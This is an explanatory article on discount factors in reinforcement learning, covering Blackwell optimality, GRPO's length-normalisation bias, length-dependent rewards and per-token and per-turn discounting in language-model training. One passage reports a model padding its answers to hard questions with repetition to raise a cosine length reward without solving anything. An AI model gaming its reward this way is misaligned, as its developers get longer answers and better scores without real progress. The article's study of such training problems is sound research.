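*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines the *Blackwell discount factor* as the value of γ above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal, and proves that it exists in every finite decision process. A designer who knew this value could choose a higher γ and use an ordinary discounted method, but *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) points out that it is generally unknown in reinforcement learning.

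A choice between two prizes shows why. An agent can take a prize of 1 now or wait for a larger one:

| Larger prize | Delay (steps) | γ needed to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | above 0.9931 |
| 2 | 10,000 | above 0.99993 |
| 1.01 | 100 | above 0.99990 |

The threshold depends on how far away the better outcome is and how much better it is. An agent that is still learning may not have found that outcome, so neither it nor its designer can work out the γ it needs. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) shows that choosing a suitable γ can be arbitrarily hard even in a simple class of long tasks with distractions.

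Researchers are still trying to bound the threshold. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) includes a result for two-player games. Fixing one player's strategy turns the game into a decision process for the other player. If a discount is above the threshold for every process made this way, it is also above the threshold for the game. To use this result, a designer would still need a bound that covers all of those processes.

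Setting γ extremely high to be safe usually slows learning, and a computer may no longer be able to tell good policies apart. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) therefore recommends a γ above the threshold but not too close to 1. For example, at γ = 0.9999999999, a certain win at step 100 is worth 0.00000001 more than one at step 200. The 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use can't represent this difference near 1, so both values round to 1 and the agent has no reason to choose the faster win.

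## Does the same choice affect language models trained on right-or-wrong rewards?

The same choice affects language models. Developers usually train them to reason by rewarding a correct final answer, with no discount for delay, so a correct answer earns the same reward after 500 words of reasoning as after 50,000. Models trained this way often write longer and longer responses, though part of that growth comes from a separate detail of the training formula.

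### A response as a game

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat each token as a step. The position is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The episode ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches its length limit, and T is the length of the response. A program then gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For agents that use tools, such as a web browser, researchers often count a whole turn as one step.

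Many developers train with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times and gets it right 4 times. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each correct answer gets an *advantage* of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

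When γ = 1, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. A discount would instead give token t of a correct answer credit in proportion to γ^(T−t), so the opening would count for less than the ending. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models use γ = 1.

Responses contain so many tokens that even a mild discount greatly reduces the credit early tokens receive. At γ = 0.999, the first token of a correct 10,000-token answer would get 0.00005 of the credit. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, initially limited responses to 32,768 tokens when training its model R1-Zero. Under the bound from Adalat and colleagues, keeping the bias within one percentage point for episodes of that length requires a γ of about 0.9999997.

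A model trained without discounting should write more whenever that makes it more likely to be right. If it gets 40% of questions right in 2,000 tokens and 50% in 8,000, the longer answers have the higher expected reward. With a per-token discount of γ = 0.9999, the expected discounted reward would be 0.33 for the shorter answers and 0.22 for the longer ones, so the model should keep its answers short and accept more mistakes.

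### Why did DeepSeek's responses grow?

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how R1-Zero learned from rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Neither reward depended on length. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. DeepSeek explains this as the model learning to solve problems by thinking for longer.

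At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. This suggests that some problems needed more tokens than the old limit allowed. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, reports that DeepScaleR's performance also improved each time its developers raised the limit, first from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 24,000.

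But making responses longer doesn't by itself make them more accurate. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tried several ways of encouraging length during training. All of them produced longer responses, but all except one hurt performance. The exception rewarded reasoning actions rather than length. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), a length reward made a small image-reading model write much more, but its accuracy stayed about the same. So extra tokens seem to help when the model uses them for something useful, which a length reward doesn't guarantee.

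Responses also don't always get longer during training. *Rank-R1* (2025) trained models to rank documents and found no noticeable increase in length, even though rewards rose throughout. It suggests this is because the task rarely needs long reasoning and the models had already learned to follow instructions. The first reason is what you'd expect if models write more only when doing so earns more reward.

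An increase in response length during training can also be a return to the model's original behaviour. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Its responses became shorter and then longer, but never exceeded their original length. As they lengthened, the model's behaviour also moved back toward the original, so the penalty may have caused the increase.

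### How dividing by length favours long failures

Liu and colleagues offer another explanation for the growth. In the version of GRPO they analyse, the training formula divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Here is the resulting push on each token, using the advantages from the 16-answer example:

| Answer | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.0035 | +0.00035 |
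| Wrong | −0.0012 | −0.00012 |

A short answer gets ten times as much encouragement per token as a long one if it is correct, and ten times as much discouragement if it is wrong. Training therefore favours short answers when they are correct, but when a model keeps failing a question, training pushes it away from short failures more strongly than from long ones.

This resembles discounting, which makes winning players hurry and losing players delay, but the cause is different. A discounting player who gets −1 for a loss receives a higher return by losing later. A model trained with GRPO gets 0 for a wrong answer of any length, so writing a longer one doesn't increase its reward, but the longer answer receives a weaker correction.

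GRPO divides by length after subtracting the average reward, when wrong answers have negative advantages, so the division favours long failures. A discount applied to rewards of 1 and 0 wouldn't favour them. A designer can remove GRPO's bias by correcting the formula, without changing the rewards or γ.

Dr. GRPO, a method from Liu and colleagues, divides the loss for each response by a constant instead of the response's length, so each token of a wrong answer gets the same penalty however long the answer is. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which had given extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right.

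One experiment compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using competition mathematics problems. With both methods, responses lengthened as rewards rose. Under GRPO they kept lengthening after the rewards had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On test questions, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and the two methods had similar accuracy.

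So the bias probably explains some of the growth, especially in wrong answers, but not all of it. Since Liu and colleagues removed both divisions at once, their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. It's also unclear how much the bias affected R1-Zero, because the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by response length, and the answer depends on whether DeepSeek's code does.

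The bias also appears in implementations of PPO, an older training method than GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source ones, and all five divided by response length even though PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect programmers carried the habit over from *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Every sequence in pretraining has the same length, so dividing by it favours none of them.

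Other experiments support the link between wrong answers and length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method led to longer outputs when models learned from both correct and incorrect responses than when they learned only from correct ones. Practical guides such as *What Broke & Why* (2026) also explain that averaging over tokens dilutes the penalty on long wrong answers.

The bias seems to matter less for accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers alone with training on wrong answers alone, and the performance trends stayed the same after the bias was corrected. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found that agents learned from fewer examples with RLOO, a related method without this division. But the paper attributes the improvement to RLOO's use of fresh responses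 from the current model, not to the missing division.

### Rewards that depend on length

Undiscounted training can also make responses too long to be useful. Yeo and colleagues trained two models with γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Responses grew until many hit the 16,000-token limit before the model had finished answering, so accuracy collapsed. A model that maximised its expected reward wouldn't do this, since an unfinished answer scores 0. The length bias may have contributed, because they used OpenRLHF, one of the five PPO implementations that divide by response length.

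They then replaced the plain reward with a *cosine reward*, which changes smoothly with length:

R(L) = r_L + ½ × (r₀ − r_L) × (1 + cos(π × L/L_max))

L is the response length and L_max is the maximum length allowed. The reward starts at r₀ for an empty response and moves toward r_L as L approaches L_max. For correct answers it falls from 2 to 1, and for wrong answers it rises from −10 to 0. A response that reaches L_max gets −10.

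| Length, as a share of the limit | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.85 | −8.5 |
| One half | 1.50 | −5.0 |
| Three quarters | 1.15 | −1.5 |

Yeo and colleagues designed this reward to make a failing model delay, because they wanted it to think for longer about questions it was unlikely to answer correctly. The reward stabilised both response length and training accuracy, and the model did better on later tests than one trained with the plain reward.

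With enough training, however, the model started padding its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. This could raise a failing model's reward from −8.5 to −1.5 without any progress on the problem. Yeo and colleagues added a penalty for repeated passages, which led to shorter responses and better test results.

They also tried a reward that rose from 0 to 10 with the length of a correct answer and gave 0 for any wrong one. Responses became much longer because the reward favored prolonging correct answers even when the extra length served no other purpose. Test performance suffered because the model became worse at stopping before the limit.

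Another kind of penalty compares a response with other correct answers to the same question. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests one that uses

f = σ((length − mean)/standard deviation)

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. An answer of average length has f = 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation longer has f = 0.73. A separate constant sets how much this costs. Because the comparison is within one question, a hard problem that always needs 10,000 tokens isn't penalised for being hard, as it would be under an ordinary discount.

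### Discounting tokens

Yeo and colleagues also tested discounts directly, keeping the cosine reward and the repetition penalty but giving each its own γ. These are the accuracies (in percent) of a model based on Llama-3.1-8B on two mathematics tests, a science and engineering test, and a general knowledge and reasoning test. The repetition penalty had γ = 0.99 in all three trained versions.

| Discount on the answer's reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
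|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| γ = 1 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| γ = 0.999 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| γ = 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

At γ = 0.99, the model did worse on every test than before this training. Credit for the answer halves with every 69 tokens before it, so the early reasoning that made the answer possible gets almost none. Discounting also made the model switch approaches more often. It used the word "alternatively" more and abandoned ideas that didn't quickly lead to an answer.

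Discounting the repetition penalty with γ = 0.999 instead of 1, while keeping γ = 1 for the answer, raised the MATH-500 score from 55.7% to 58.0%. This makes sense because the tokens that cause a repetition are close to it, while the reasoning that leads to an answer can be thousands of tokens away.

In this experiment the discount gave more credit to later tokens, but a discount can also credit all tokens equally. Nota and Thomas pointed out that the full gradient of a discounted objective includes an extra weight of γ^t. Multiplying γ^t by γ^(T−t) gives γ^T, so every token in a correct answer gets the same credit, and longer answers get less. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a 2025 method that does essentially this by multiplying the reward by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens.

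Combining this discount with GRPO can penalize a correct answer. Suppose a model gives four answers to a question. Two are wrong, one is correct after 1,000 tokens, and one is correct after 4,000. At γ = 0.999, the rewards are 0, 0, 0.368 and 0.018, which average 0.096. The long correct answer is 0.078 below average, so training discourages it almost as strongly as the wrong answers. This can make the model less likely to reason at length even when it needs to in order to solve that kind of problem.

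Researchers have tried several ways around this. One method in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* gives shorter correct answers more weight but keeps the learning signal positive for all correct answers. *SHAPE* (2026) splits reasoning into segments and gradually lowers the discount factor from 1 to a fixed minimum as a segment gets longer. It includes a proof that correct solutions of any length still get a higher total reward than wrong ones. *Learning When to Think* gives each mode of reasoning its own base reward and discount, so a mode meant for hard questions needn't face the same pressure to be brief.

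### Discounting turns

An agent may take dozens of turns rather than thousands of tokens, so a discount per turn can be larger without wiping out the credit for early decisions. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* describes an agent that carries out research over many steps. If a trajectory ends with a correct answer, step i gets a reward of

r × γ^(T−i)

where r is the reward for the result and γ is below 1. Moonshot AI says it added the discount to promote efficiency, because it encourages the model to find shorter ways of exploring.

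The discount applies only to correct trajectories, which avoids giving the agent a reason to delay failure.

The most detailed recent test of a discount per turn is *ProCredit*, in which models with γ = 0.95 took fewer turns but completed fewer tasks. Ma and colleagues also broke the results down by difficulty. Here are the figures for their model with 9 billion parameters:

| Tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Completed, γ = 1 | Completed, γ = 0.95 |
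|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

The discount cut the most turns from hard tasks, where it also halved the completion rate. The harm grew with model size. The largest model, with 35 billion parameters, completed 78.7% of all tasks at γ = 1 but 65.1% at γ = 0.95.

Ma and colleagues call the cause a "length tax". At γ = 0.95, an extra turn that leaves the task unchanged lowers the credit of every earlier turn by 5% of the discounted value of the rewards still to come. The reduction is the same whether the extra turn is a pointless query or a check that prevents a later mistake. The shortest attempt had the highest average credit in more than 90% of the groups where every attempt succeeded. Recalculating the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1 lowered this share to between 5% and 16%.

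Ma and colleagues found that discounting could still do harm when they applied it only if every attempt at a task succeeded, so that speed mattered only in comparing successful attempts. It made little difference to the smallest model, but the 9-billion-parameter model completed 73.6% of tasks instead of 78.2%, and the largest completed 74.3% instead of 78.7%. Perhaps the models learned to hurry on tasks they could already do and then hurried on harder ones too.

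Part of the harm from discounting may be specific to this method. It assigns credit by combining a score for the whole attempt with a score for each turn, and Ma and colleagues discounted only the turn scores. When γ is below 1, the two scores therefore correspond to different objectives. But another method, GiGPO, also did worse with a discount. Its completion rate for the largest model was 57.0% at γ = 0.95 and 74.4% at γ = 1.

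These results make γ = 0.95 look like a poor choice for such tasks, but they don't rule out all discounts. The effective horizon is 20 turns at γ = 0.95 and 100 turns at γ = 0.99, so a 30-turn attempt runs past the first but takes up less than a third of the second. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes milder uses of γ to control length as largely unexplored.

### Where the comparison with games breaks down

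In a game, extra time may help the opponent more than the agent, so an undiscounted agent sometimes has a good reason to finish early. A language model solving a mathematics problem usually has no opponent, and the problem doesn't get harder while the model thinks. The model therefore has less reason to stop, except that it might change a correct answer to a wrong one or reach its length limit.

The length limit also works differently for language models. In Straka and colleagues' training games, both players got 0 if they reached the limit, which was better than losing. A language model that reaches its limit typically gets 0 too, but a wrong answer gets the same reward, so the model gains nothing by stalling and does at least as well by guessing just before the limit.

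Limits don't determine the average length, though. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that responses settled at around 9,000 tokens in one project with a 24,000-token limit and around 5,000 in another with a 16,000-token limit. A higher limit can also make learning harder. With the same number of training examples, Yeo and colleagues got better results with a limit of 8,000 tokens than with 4,000 or 16,000. They suggest that models need more training to make good use of a longer limit.

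Discounting each token penalises a language model for thinking longer, because its reasoning tokens count as steps. A chess program can examine thousands of positions before it moves without adding to the length of the game, so discounting penalises it only for the number of moves played.

AlphaStar's developers could leave out the discount because a slow win counts as much as a fast one in StarCraft, but every token a language model writes costs money. If a correct answer is worth $1 and a million tokens cost $10, then writing 5,000 more tokens costs 5 cents, which is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. A model trained with γ = 1 would write them for any increase in that chance, however small.

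Discounting is a poor way to penalize extra tokens. With rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a discounted wrong answer still earns 0 whether it takes 100 tokens or 30,000, so discounting doesn't train the model to stop early on a question it is sure to get wrong. A small penalty for each token would, because a short wrong answer would then score higher than a long one.
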